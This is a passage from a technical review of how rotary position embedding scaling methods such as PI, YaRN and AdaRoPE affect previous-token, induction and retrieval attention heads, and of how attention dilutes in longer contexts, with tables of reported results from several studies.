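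Real heads are scored by dividing a prompt into blocks, swapping two of them, and comparing the average attention on the two locations before and after the swap. A head gets a high positional score if the average at each location stays the same, and a high symbolic score if the two averages switch locations. The main test used Gemma 2 2B on a prompt containing a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person's colour.

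Content heads mostly used slow pairs, and positional heads used moderately fast ones. The heads that used the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with Gemma 7B, where previous-token heads use the fastest pairs. But the test may miss such heads because it measures attention from the last token of the prompt. From that position, a previous-token head would attend to part of the question and give tiny, almost equal weights to all the blocks in the list.

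Urrutia and colleagues also trained small one-head models on tasks that require either position or content. The head did well on the positional task only when it had fairly fast pairs. This is the strongest evidence that slowing every pair would damage positional behaviour, but it comes from toy models.

A third measure requires no text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses a head's query and key matrices to calculate how much rotation can change the head's scores, relative to its scores without rotation. The result, ρ, is zero if position cannot affect the scores at the distances sampled. A high value shows only that the head could use position, which it may not do on a given text.

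### What scaling should do

The construction makes it possible to calculate the effect of each scaling method. Suppose a previous-token head uses the 21 fastest pairs of the running example (pairs 0 to 20) equally, with a score of 40 for the previous token. Extending the window by s = 8, with no training, gives these weights:

| Method | Weight on the previous token | Most-attended token |
|---|---|---|
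| No scaling | 95% | 1 back |
| YaRN, without its temperature | 95% | 1 back |
| NTK-aware | 90% | 1 back |
| Base 500,000 | 85% | 1 back |
| PI | 0.8% | 8 back, with 14% |

YaRN doesn't change these pairs, so the pattern stays the same. NTK-aware scaling and a larger base slow some of them but hardly affect the fastest. PI stretches the whole pattern eightfold, so the head attends to a broad group of tokens centred eight places back and gives the previous token almost no attention.

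Training can repair only part of this damage. A small change to the key's angle would move the peak back to a distance of 1, but adjacent tokens would still get almost equal scores. With the same mix of pairs, the head would need scores about 60 times as large to put 95 percent of its weight on one token again. The head could also rely more on the fastest pairs, or the task could be split across several heads. This lasting loss of resolution may partly explain why LLaMA 7B did worse on MMLU after fine-tuning with PI than with YaRN.

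The calculation assumes a perfectly aligned head that ignores content. Real heads can also combine fast and slow pairs. The Gemma head that detects apostrophes uses fast pairs to detect them and a slow pair to attend to the start of the text by default. The slow pair makes only about a quarter turn over Gemma's 8,000-token window. YaRN would slow this pair's rotation and leave the fast pairs unchanged, so the head could detect apostrophes as before while its default behaviour changed.

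### What researchers have measured

Gelberg and colleagues tested the prediction on one positional head in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They identified it by measuring how strongly each head's average attention favoured particular relative positions. When they applied YaRN at s = 2 without further training, the head's average attention weights stayed similar. But in a content head, YaRN shifted attention substantially between tokens around a distant needle.

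This result is expected from the mechanism, but the evidence is limited. It covers a single head in a small model at a mild scaling factor, and the similarity is shown in a plot but not quantified. An average profile could also hide changes on individual tokens. Gelberg and colleagues describe the finding as a property of rotary scaling in general, but they plotted only YaRN, and the reasoning does not extend to PI.

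*AdaRoPE* makes a seemingly opposite claim, that scaling causes previous-token heads to drift towards tokens further back. That is correct for PI, as the table shows. But the paper also criticises YaRN and larger bases for this, because they treat all heads alike, and it does not measure the drift. Treating all heads alike does little harm to a previous-token head if the method leaves the pairs that head uses largely unchanged.

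Task performance also provides evidence against PI. In a separate 2026 paper cited in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu and others showed that PI can help with dependencies that stretch as the input gets longer, but impairs retrieval at fixed distances and precise local alignment. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that models learn to use the frequencies that suit the distances between related tokens in their training data, and that these distances also determine whether PI works on longer inputs. An adjective, for example, usually stays next to its noun however long the document is, so PI suits this relationship badly because it rescales every distance.

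### Induction depends on a previous-token head

Induction heads match content, and their attention scores depend little on position. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, Bento found correlations of −0.55 to −0.74 between ρ and a head's induction score. The ten strongest induction heads in each model had ρ values in the bottom 7 to 30 percent. But induction heads depend on position indirectly, through the previous-token heads whose output they match.

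The best measurement of this dependence comes from Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*. For each rotary pair, the contribution to the score splits into two parts:

|q| |k| [cos(α − β) cos(Δθ) − sin(α − β) sin(Δθ)]

The cosine part is the same for Δ and −Δ, so it peaks or dips at the current token. The sine part changes sign and can move the peak to one side. Li removed the sine part from one head at a time, which leaves the head in place but makes its response to position the same for Δ and −Δ. Without the sine part, the previous-token head in the table would give 93 percent of its weight to the current token.

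Li did this for every head in three models and measured the loss on an induction task. In each model, the largest increase came from one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores:

| Model | Head | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | layer 5, head 2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | layer 1, head 11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | layer 14, head 26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

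A loss of 0.52 means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 59 percent, and a loss of 2.24 means 11 percent. In Llama, the probability fell from 74 to 40 percent. Between 92 and 99 percent of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. The weights of the Pythia-410m head fit this explanation because its output matches the key content that each of the three tested induction heads attends to better than any other earlier head's output does.

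PI has a similar effect to this ablation at short range. At a distance of one token and s = 8, it shrinks the sine part of every pair to between 12 and 15 percent of its former size. The sine part recovers at longer distances, so the previous-token head doesn't lose its direction altogether, but it copies from the wrong place. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the vector at "sat" would contain a blend of words from further back instead of a clear copy of "cat", and the induction head would have nothing reliable to match. YaRN and NTK-aware scaling keep the sine part of the fastest pairs, so the first step of induction should still work with them.

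Scaling could do more damage than Li's ablation because it changes all the heads in the affected layers at once. Li found almost no effect from individually changing several other heads with strong previous-token scores, perhaps because other heads could do the same job. Scaling would change those backup heads too.

However, the ablation doesn't predict how a model will work after long-context training. Li also trained two-layer models from scratch with a penalty that eliminated the sine part. They still learned induction, though it took about 1.4 times as many steps, and their previous-token head used only the cosine part. An extended model could likewise find another way to attend to the previous token, though it starts from trained weights and gets far less training. The induction heads might then still work, but they could be getting their input from a different head.

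### Scaling only half of the heads

If positional heads tolerate scaling, a model should lose little when YaRN scales only those heads. Bento tried something close to this in Mistral-7B without further training, applying YaRN at s = 4 to the half of the heads with the highest ρ and leaving the other half unscaled.

| Heads with YaRN | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
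| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| Half (highest ρ) | 12.92 | 130.34 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |

Bento presents this as a preliminary proof of concept for choosing which heads to scale. But both lengths are inside Mistral's native window, where the original rotation already works without scaling. Scaling fewer heads would probably do less harm regardless of which heads were chosen, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half or with the low-ρ half. Beyond the native window, the unscaled content heads would reach rotation angles that never occurred in training, so the advantage could disappear at the lengths where extension is needed.

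At 4,096 tokens, scaling the high-ρ half of the heads accounts for 93 percent of the total increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity), and scaling the rest adds the other 7 percent. This result seems to contradict the idea that YaRN spares positional heads, but the high-ρ half contains 512 heads, many of which probably use medium or slow pairs and do not attend to a fixed offset.

The perplexities are also hard to believe. YaRN normally reduces performance on short inputs much less than this, even without training. In *AdaRoPE*'s tests with Llama 3 8B at s = 8, the average score on seven short benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 62.5, and the score on RULER at 8K fell from 82.4 to 75.8. Bento attributes the high values at 4,096 tokens to testing near the context limit, but the unscaled model had a perplexity of 5.44 at the same length. An error in how the experiment applied YaRN seems more likely,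 and the result is weak evidence about positional heads either way.

The claim that previous-token and induction heads survive YaRN and NTK-aware scaling is an inference from how RoPE's fast-rotating dimension pairs work, supported by a plot of one head under YaRN. Nobody seems to have counted these heads before and after extension to see how many keep their role, which would settle much of the question. Nor does anyone seem to have checked whether the same heads still supply induction after long-context training.

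## Heads that attend by content

Even scaling methods that don't disrupt positional heads compress the slow rotary pairs, which content heads rely on. Gelberg and colleagues therefore claim that no rescaling can work without further training. Their argument explains why some scaled models fail, but their claim about all rescaling is too strong.

### Why scaling should shift content heads

The argument has four steps:

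1. Content heads match tokens mainly through slow pairs.
2. Texts longer than the native window take these pairs to untrained angles.
3. To prevent this, a scaling method has to give them a multiplier of 1/s or less.
4. This changes a pair's angle at a distance of Δ tokens by (1 − gᵣ)θᵣΔ, where gᵣ is the multiplier. The change grows with distance, so attention shifts most between distant tokens, which are the ones that long-context tasks depend on.

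In the running example at s = 8, YaRN changes the angle of pair 46 by 0.01 radians at a distance of 10 tokens and by 1.17 radians at 1,000. Suppose a head matches content through this pair alone and its score peaks at distance 0. A match 1,000 tokens back adds 24 percent of the maximum score before scaling and 99 percent after. A match 10 tokens back adds almost the maximum in both cases.

Gelberg and colleagues use this shift to explain why their YaRN model retrieved no better than if its input had been cut to the native window. Perplexity doesn't show this failure because recent text is enough to predict most next words.

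They also ran the needle test at larger scaling factors on SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and a native window of 2,048 tokens. These are the percentages of needles retrieved, averaged over all depths:

| Method | 2× native window | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the text (calculated) | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2, another rescaling method | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
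| No rotation (DroPE) | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

The first row shows the fraction of needles, 1/s, that a model would find if it read only the last native window and retrieved perfectly from it. YaRN finds almost exactly this fraction at all three lengths.

DroPE, Gelberg and colleagues' own method, removes the rotation from every layer and then trains the model further at its original length. A head without rotation has no angles to shift, so DroPE's better results support the idea that the rotation hinders these heads. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the rotation, because SmolLM also got at least 30 billion tokens of extra training with DroPE, and the researchers normalised its queries and keys and tuned its attention temperature for longer texts.

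### Whether retrieval has to fail

Step 2 holds only if the slowest pair's wavelength is longer than the native window. Gelberg and colleagues give the example of a head with 64 dimensions and a base of 10,000. They count at least five frequencies that don't complete a turn in 32,000 tokens, but their formula gives two. With a native window of about 47,000 tokens there would be none, and the model would need no compression. Few models are in this position because developers have raised the base along with the window. In a 128-dimension head with a base of 500,000, the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn.

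Large bases also weaken the argument, because a pair that hardly turns can go past its trained angles and still contribute almost the same amount to the score. Wu and colleagues note in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that with a base of 500,000, the slowest pair completes about a hundredth of a turn in 32,768 tokens.

The half-billion-parameter model that Gelberg and colleagues trained themselves is an extreme case, with a base of 1 million and a native window of 1,024 tokens. Over 2,048 tokens, 11 of the 32 pairs in each head turn less than 14 degrees. If the query and key point the same way before rotation, these pairs add at least 97 percent of their maximum to the attention score at any distance within that length, with or without scaling. Yet without scaling, the model retrieved nothing at 2,048 tokens. This failure must come from something other than the rotation of the slow pairs,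 possibly from the pairs that turn further.

Step 4 shows that attention shifts, but not that the shift does harm. Beyond the native window, a head has no trained scores to depart from. Position interpolation (PI) even gives it the same scores there as at shorter distances seen in training. If disturbed content heads were the whole problem, PI should retrieve at least as well as YaRN, but SmolLM found no needles at all with PI. PI more likely fails because it damages previous-token heads, which many retrieval heads need in order to copy. That damage can't explain YaRN's failures, because YaRN doesn't change the fast pairs.

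Wu and colleagues offer a rival account, in which the main problem for retrieval is blurred positions and the main problem for reasoning is unstable content matching. They ranked 49 task settings by which of the two problems the heads were more prone to. In both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning tasks were mostly towards the unstable-matching end of the ranking, and retrieval tasks with several keys were mostly towards the blurred-positions end.

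This ranking is only relative, so in any model some tasks would rank towards each problem. The two models' rankings also differed sharply on three tasks that ask for the item next to a given one. Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs according to the ranking improved accuracy in about 64 percent of settings. But Wu and colleagues tried several strengths on the same examples and reported the best, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

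The clearest evidence that retrieval doesn't have to fail comes from a larger model, Llama 3 8B. In *AdaRoPE*'s tests, it scored 82 on RULER at its native 8K. With YaRN and no further training, it scored 71 at 16K, 67 at 32K and 13 at 64K. The paper gives no results for truncated input. If truncation lost every answer outside the last 8K, the score would be about 41 at 16K, 21 at 32K and 10 at 64K. This estimate is rough because not all RULER tasks ask for a single passage, but the model was clearly using text from well beyond its native window at 16K and 32K. At 64K, it scored little better than the estimate for truncated input. Tian and colleagues got a far higher score at 128K with the same model and method, so the test set-up must also matter a great deal.

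The limit of 1/s in step 3 may not be strict either. The frequencies that *AdaRoPE* learns for each head differ from YaRN's mostly in the slow pairs. Compared with YaRN, these pairs turn more slowly in early layers and faster in deeper layers, where they go past their trained angles. This tuning, which also adjusts the strength of attention, raised the 64K score from 13 to 52.

If a content head's slow pairs rotate noticeably, scaling must change its scores. Whether the model can still retrieve information seems to depend on its size and training. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether the changed scores affect retrieval, for example by running a scaled model and restoring the original attention pattern in its content heads alone.

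### Retrieval heads without their slow pairs

The first step of the argument, that content heads rely on slow pairs, has the strongest support because researchers have tested it by removing dimensions. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) explains why a head would learn to rely on them. The answer to a question can be at any distance, so a fast pair can be at any angle, and no choice of query and key makes its contribution reliably positive.

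In the first experiment, a single attention head was trained to look up values by their keys at varying positions. With RoPE, the head gave little weight to its fast-rotating dimensions, and removing them hardly changed its loss. This pattern did not appear without RoPE.

Chiang and Yogatama then gave three instruction-tuned models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They counted a head as a retrieval head if the question and answer tokens gave more than half of their attention to the instructions and documents. This is a looser definition than the retrieval score. In these heads they masked the fastest or slowest of the 128 dimensions, with these effects on accuracy (in percent):

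| Dimensions masked | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

The distance between the answer and the question mattered in two of the three models. With the 16 slowest dimensions masked, Llama's accuracy fell from 60 to 14 percent when the answer was in the first document, but did not fall when it was in the last, just before the question. OLMo-2 showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Qwen did equally badly wherever the answer was. At short distances, dimension pairs that rotate at medium speed have not turned far, so heads may be able to use them to match content.

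The experiment did not include random dimensions or other heads as controls, so it could not rule out that masking the slow dimensions harms any head, or that it does harm simply because those dimensions have the largest values. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) added both controls. The needle was a random five-character passphrase hidden in text from public-domain books. A head counted as a retrieval head if its strongest attention at the answer position fell on the needle in more than a tenth of tests. Removing all 87 retrieval heads from OLMo-2 cut its accuracy from 1.00 to 0, while removing 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

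Bayram then zeroed dimensions in the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2, using texts of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random dimensions cut it only to 0.98. Zeroing the 16 slowest cut it to 0.89, and zeroing the 16 fastest had no effect. Zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers also had no effect, but this control is weaker than it appears, because zeroing 16 dimensions made only a small difference even in retrieval heads.

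Slow dimensions evidently do more than long-range retrieval. Zeroing the 16 slowest raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity by 10 percent, and Bayram notes that Chiang and Yogatama saw worse results on short maths problems when they masked slow dimensions. In OLMo-2 the damage seemed specific to retrieval, because zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 2.17 to 2.19. But a perplexity that low suggests that the text was repetitive or that the model had memorised it.

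Bayram repeated the test in other model families, zeroing the slowest eighth of the dimensions in about half of each model's retrieval heads. Accuracy was 1.00 in every model beforehand:

| Model | Retrieval heads found | Accuracy after zeroing in half of them | After zeroing in other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
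| Gemma-2-9B | 45 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell in all five models, but the drops are hard to compare because they depend on how many heads the test covers. In Mistral, zeroing the slow dimensions in 30 of the 97 heads barely changed accuracy, while zeroing them in all 97 cut it to 0.31, so a test on a few heads can easily miss the effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the drop was also slightly larger at 8,192 tokens than at 4,096.

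Mistral is the exception among the controls, since zeroing the same dimensions in other heads destroyed retrieval completely. Bayram attributes this to how retrieval heads were identified, because a stricter measure of copying gave a clean result. The work is a single-author preprint that nobody else has reproduced, and most runs on models other than OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B used one random seed. Two of its tables report drops of 0.72 and 0.925 for Qwen2.5-7B in what should be the same condition. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, particularly since Chiang and Yogatama found the same direction with a different task and definition.

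*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the same property to select which tokens to read. It compares only the slow pairs of retrieval heads, which takes less compute than calculating the full scores.

These findings support the first step of Gelberg and colleagues' argument but make the fourth less convincing for models with large bases. In OLMo-2, which has a base of 500,000, the 32 slowest dimensions form 16 pairs, and none of these pairs turns more than about 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens. If the query and key are aligned, slowing these pairs changes their contribution to the attention score by less than 3 percent over that distance. The pairs most clearly necessary for retrieval are therefore among those that scaling disturbs least. Scaling could still disturb these heads through pairs of medium speed, which neither set of experiments removed separately.

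### The base and the number of retrieval heads

Bayram also tested whether a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming. Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads. Llama-3.1-8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47. Qwen2.5-7B, with a base of 1,000,000, had 59, although it has only 784 heads and the two Llama models have 1,024 each.

These counts give no sign that a large base prevents retrieval heads, but they don't show that it produces more of them. OLMo-2 has 87 retrieval heads, 40 more than Llama 3.1, which has the same base. Llama 2 and Qwen differ by less than half as many, though their bases differ by a factor of 100. The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* cites evidence that the frequencies a model uses depend on its training length as well as its base. The number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2 changed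 several-fold during pretraining, even though its base stayed constant.

Comparing finished models also can't show how raising the base partway through training changes a model. That would take two copies of the same model, trained further on the same data with different bases.

### Which pairs extended models use

In *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after context extension. They calculated how much each rotary pair added to the attention score for randomly chosen pairs of tokens, and recorded the five largest contributors. In most heads of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, slowly rotating pairs contributed the most. The distribution hardly changed in versions of the two models extended to 64K tokens with YaRN.

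The dominant pair for a query and key is an average of the pair numbers, weighted heavily towards the largest contributions. Among the tokens that received the most attention, the dominant pair in some heads varied systematically with the distance between tokens. In the original Llama 2, this relationship changed abruptly past 4,096 tokens, while in extended versions it stretched to cover the new range.

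The stretching matches the arithmetic for slow pairs. At s = 16, a slow pair has the same angle at 16,000 tokens as it had at 1,000 before, so a pair that was dominant at 1,000 tokens should now be dominant at 16,000. At a fixed distance, though, a different pair may now be dominant. Hong and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the shift that Gelberg and colleagues describe, because a head can use the same pairs to the same extent overall and still divide its attention differently between two particular tokens.

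The YaRN models had also been fine-tuned, and Hong and colleagues did not analyse how this affected the heads. Their comparison doesn't show whether the heads used the same pairs throughout or drifted after scaling and then recovered.

Hong and colleagues use "Positional Heads" to mean heads whose dominant pair varies strongly with distance, not previous-token heads. They consider these heads important for long-range reading. Positional Heads may overlap with retrieval heads, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

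The evidence that these heads matter also depends on the extension method. SelfExtend maps large distances onto trained ones without fine-tuning. On questions that combine facts from several documents, in texts over 8K tokens, removing the top 5 percent of these heads from a SelfExtend model lowered its score from 40 to 8, while removing random heads lowered it only to 37. With CLEX, which learns how to scale the frequencies, removing the top 5 percent lowered the score from 28 to 27, while removing random heads lowered it to 22.

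## Attention spread over more tokens

Rescaling the rotation changes the scores a head gives to tokens. But a longer text would change the head's attention weights even if every score stayed the same, because softmax divides a fixed total among more tokens. This effect, known as attention dilution, occurs with any position encoding or none.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a head scores one target token higher than all the others by a margin M, and the others all have equal scores. In a text of n tokens, the target's weight is

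weight = e^M / (e^M + n − 1)

With a margin M of 10, e^M is about 22,000. The target gets a weight of 0.84 in a text of 4,096 tokens and 0.14 in a text of 131,072. In the longer text, the head would keep a perfect retrieval score, but it would copy only about a sixth as much from the target, and 86 percent of its attention would go to the rest of the text.

To bring the weight back to 0.84, the margin has to grow by ln(131,071 / 4,095), or about 3.5. The increase is the same for every head because it depends only on how much longer the text is. Making the query vectors 35 percent longer would be enough for a head with a margin of 10, but a head with a margin of 3 would need them to be more than twice as long. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that worst-case retrieval needs a margin that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the context length.

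Dilution also affects heads that have nothing to retrieve. If such a head attends to an attention sink with a margin of 10, then at 131,072 tokens most of its attention goes to the text instead, and the head starts adding an average over thousands of unrelated tokens to the model's computation. With a margin of 20, the sink still receives 0.9997 of the attention at the same length.

### One temperature for every head

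Position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and a larger base do nothing about dilution, so heads have to acquire larger margins in training. YaRN adds a temperature to its frequency blend, which multiplies every attention score by

(0.1 ln s + 1)²

The factor is squared because YaRN multiplies both the query and the key by 0.1 ln s + 1. At s = 32, the scores grow by a factor of 1.81. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to the factors that gave LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters the lowest perplexity at various values of s, without fine-tuning. They fitted one value for all heads, using perplexity, which depends mostly on recent text.

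The temperature has very different effects on heads with different margins:

| Margin | Weight on target at 4,096 tokens | At 131,072 tokens | At 131,072 with YaRN's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 14% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.11% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.49% | 0.015% | 0.18% |

Dilution lowers every head's margin by the same 3.5 points, but a multiplier raises large margins the most. The break-even margin is 1 / (0.2 + 0.01 ln s), which is 4.3 at s = 32. Heads above it put more attention on their target than before extension, and heads below it put less. Using one temperature for all heads therefore changes the balance between them. Before extension, the head with a margin of 10 gave its target about 170 times as much weight as the head with a margin of 3 gave its own. Afterward, it gives about 570 times as much.

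*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives the score multiplier at which attention switches from spread out to concentrated. When all competitors have equal scores, this critical value is ln n / M, where n is the number of tokens and M is the margin between the top score and the rest. At 131,072 tokens, it is 1.18 for a margin of 10 and 3.9 for a margin of 3. YaRN's multiplier of 1.81 falls between them. Otherwise, the critical value depends on how many competitors score close to the top, so it can differ between heads and even between two tokens in the same head. The best growth rate also varied between models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, perplexity was lowest when the multiplier grew with the square of ln n or slightly faster, while a small GPT trained from scratch learned multipliers that grew roughly with the square root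 of ln n.

Unless the model recalculates s for each input, the temperature also applies to short texts, which have no extra tokens to compensate for. In the example, the head with a margin of 3 would put 5.3 percent of its attention on the target at 4,096 tokens instead of 0.49 percent. The effect on short tasks seems mixed. When Peng and colleagues added the temperature to the frequency blend in LLaMA 7B at s = 16, scores fell on two of four short benchmarks and rose on the other two.

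### High entropy where needle tests fail

Researchers usually measure the spread of attention by its entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the attention weights p

Entropy is zero when one token gets all the attention and ln n when all n tokens get equal shares. For the head with a margin of 10, entropy rises from 1.7 at 4,096 tokens to 10.5 at 131,072. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) attributes the benefit of YaRN's temperature to larger scores, which offset the rise in entropy.

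Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, compared attention entropy with needle-in-a-haystack results in Llama 2 7B. They varied the text's length and the needle's depth, and averaged the entropy over the tokens of the model's answer. The model often failed where entropy was high, both across depths at a given length and across lengths at a given depth.

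They then fine-tuned the model with NTK-aware scaling on sequences of either 4K or 32K tokens, with the same total number of training tokens in each case. Training at 4K hardly changed the entropy. After training at 32K, entropy at about 64,000 tokens was mostly below 5, and the model passed many more needle tests, especially on long texts.

This result would be expected if heads had lost strength and training restored it. But heads could also have learned to handle the changed rotation at long range, because the 32K sequences contained distances that the 4K sequences did not. Average entropy doesn't show whether the original retrieval heads recovered or other heads took over retrieval, so it's unclear whether any head lost its role. Low entropy also isn't always a good sign. A head that attends only to a sink has almost zero entropy, and *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context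 Retrieval* (2026) cautions that concentrated attention may still be on irrelevant tokens.

### Cause or symptom

High entropy could cause the failures or be a side effect of scores that are already wrong. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, separated the two with a 1.1-billion-parameter model that has no position encoding and therefore no unseen rotation angles. Its entropy and perplexity still began to climb at the same point, somewhat past its training length of 2,048 tokens. Multiplying every score by 1.2 cut its perplexity on books at 4,096 tokens from 327 to 16. In a matching RoPE model without rotary scaling, no multiplier from 0.8 to 1.4 extended the usable length. High entropy in that model was at least partly a symptom of the untrained angles, which sharpening attention could not correct.

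For retrieval, the best test comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They trained a 345-million-parameter model on 8,192-token sequences and let only its faster pairs rotate, so longer texts brought no new angles. Average entropy rose from 4.4 at 8K to 7.1 at 64K. At 32K the model found a single needle in 75 percent of tests, but picked the right one among several in only 4 percent. The researchers then multiplied the query at each position p beyond 8,192 by

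1 + 0.1 ln(p / 8,192)

This multiplier halved the rise in entropy and largely restored both kinds of retrieval at 32K. (In the worked example, it exactly preserves the attention weight of a head with a margin of 10.) Since the model's weights didn't change, its heads must still have been able to tell the needle from the rest of the text, but their attention to it had weakened, which caused many of the failures.

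Stable entropy does not guarantee accuracy at longer contexts, though. Hu and colleagues also tested a sparse-attention model that selects a fixed number of text blocks to read. Its entropy changed by 0.2 between 8K and 32K, yet its single-needle accuracy fell from 89 to 25 percent. At least one layer ranked a block containing the needle first in 29 percent of tests at 8K, but in only 6 percent at 32K. This failure is closer to losing a role than to losing strength, because the model was selecting the wrong text.

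The number of tokens also matters less than the worked example suggests, because real competitors don't have equal scores. If one other token matches the target's score, it takes as much attention as 22,000 ordinary tokens. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts within each model's context window. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly at every length from 8K to 32K. When statements in the same format replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Statements that gave the river a different code caused most of the drop.

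Liu also measured how much attention the right statement received from the eight heads that attended to it most when there was no filler. In five models, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss on the answer, while the logarithm of text length explained 2 to 8 percent. Liu did not intervene on the attention, so these are correlations, but they suggest that weight on the right token is a better guide to a head's strength than entropy is. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) adds a related calculation for contexts that mix easy and hard distractors. As hard distractors replace easy ones, the shape of the decline in attention to the target depends only on the difference between the target's margins over the two kinds.

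### A separate temperature for each head

*AdaRoPE* gives direct evidence that heads in one model differ in how much their attention dilutes. It measures a head's effective length, which is 1 divided by the sum of its squared attention weights. The result is 1 if all the attention is on one token and n if n tokens share it equally. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer had an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The effective length of a head near the end of the model stayed between 1 and 2 at every text length.

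The paper argues that these differences reflect the heads' functions. A retrieval head should keep its effective length low and constant as the text grows, so it needs sharper attention. A head that gathers information from the whole text should let its effective length grow, because sharpening would leave most of that text with almost no weight. A shared temperature sharpens or flattens both kinds of head together.

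*AdaRoPE* therefore learns rotary frequencies and a temperature suited to each head. (Where several query heads share keys, they also share frequencies.) For a text of L tokens and a native window of L₀, it multiplies a head's scores by

(1/τ) · [ln(1 + max(L, L₀)/L₀)]^γ

where τ sets the head's overall sharpness and γ sets how fast it sharpens with length. Both start from a YaRN-style schedule, with γ at zero.

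Tuning raised Llama 3 8B's RULER score at 64K from 13 to 52 without changing the model's weights, so much of the ability to retrieve at that length was already present in the heads. The new frequencies also change which tokens score highest, so the improvement does not come from attention strength alone.

On a smaller model, SmolLM2 1.7B, plain YaRN scored 11.5 on RULER at 64K and the full method scored 15.8. Learning only the temperatures and keeping YaRN's frequencies gave 13.1, while learning only the frequencies gave 10.0. None of these variants learns a single temperature shared by all heads, so part of the gain could come from a better average temperature rather than from treating heads differently.

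Long-context training makes up for much of the mismatch. After 600 million tokens of training with LoRA, a method that learns small additions to the weights, Llama 3 8B scored 61.6 at 64K with YaRN and 69.1 with *AdaRoPE*. Heads can evidently adapt to a shared temperature to a large extent, though this comparison doesn't show whether each keeps its old function.

Wang and colleagues had also tried a separate multiplier for each of the 704 heads in their model without position encoding. At four times the training length, this gave less than half the perplexity of a shared multiplier. Within each layer, heads with concentrated attention got larger multipliers than heads with dispersed attention. Restoring every head's old weight on a target would require the opposite pattern, because heads with small margins need the largest multipliers. The dispersed heads probably had no single target to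 recover, which fits the distinction between retrieving and gathering. Part of the correlation may also be circular, since a larger multiplier itself concentrates a head's attention.

### Boosting the tokens that retrieval heads select

A temperature multiplies all scores, but the worked example requires adding 3.5 to the target's score alone. That would restore every head exactly, whatever its margin, if something identified the target. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval heads to identify it.

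In the first test, Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of connections, looking up the next one at each step. Its accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent as the list grew to 32K tokens. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5 percent, but the attention they gave it dropped sharply. This is the clearest sign that heads can keep their role while losing strength. However, the top 5 percent of a longer list includes more connections, so the right one could drop several places and still be counted.

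DySCO acts on this signal while the model generates its answer. For each new token, it averages the attention of a small set of retrieval heads (16 in one of the tests) and selects the tokens that together hold at least 95 percent of it, up to a limit of 8,192. It then adds a constant to the scores of those tokens in every head and lets the model produce its next token. The alternative in the comparison below is a single temperature for all heads, which Ye and colleagues tuned for different lengths on another task. The figures are accuracies in percent on the path task:

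| Model and input length | Unmodified | One temperature | DySCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 16K | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, 32K | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, 16K | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B, 32K | 21 | 19 | 33 |

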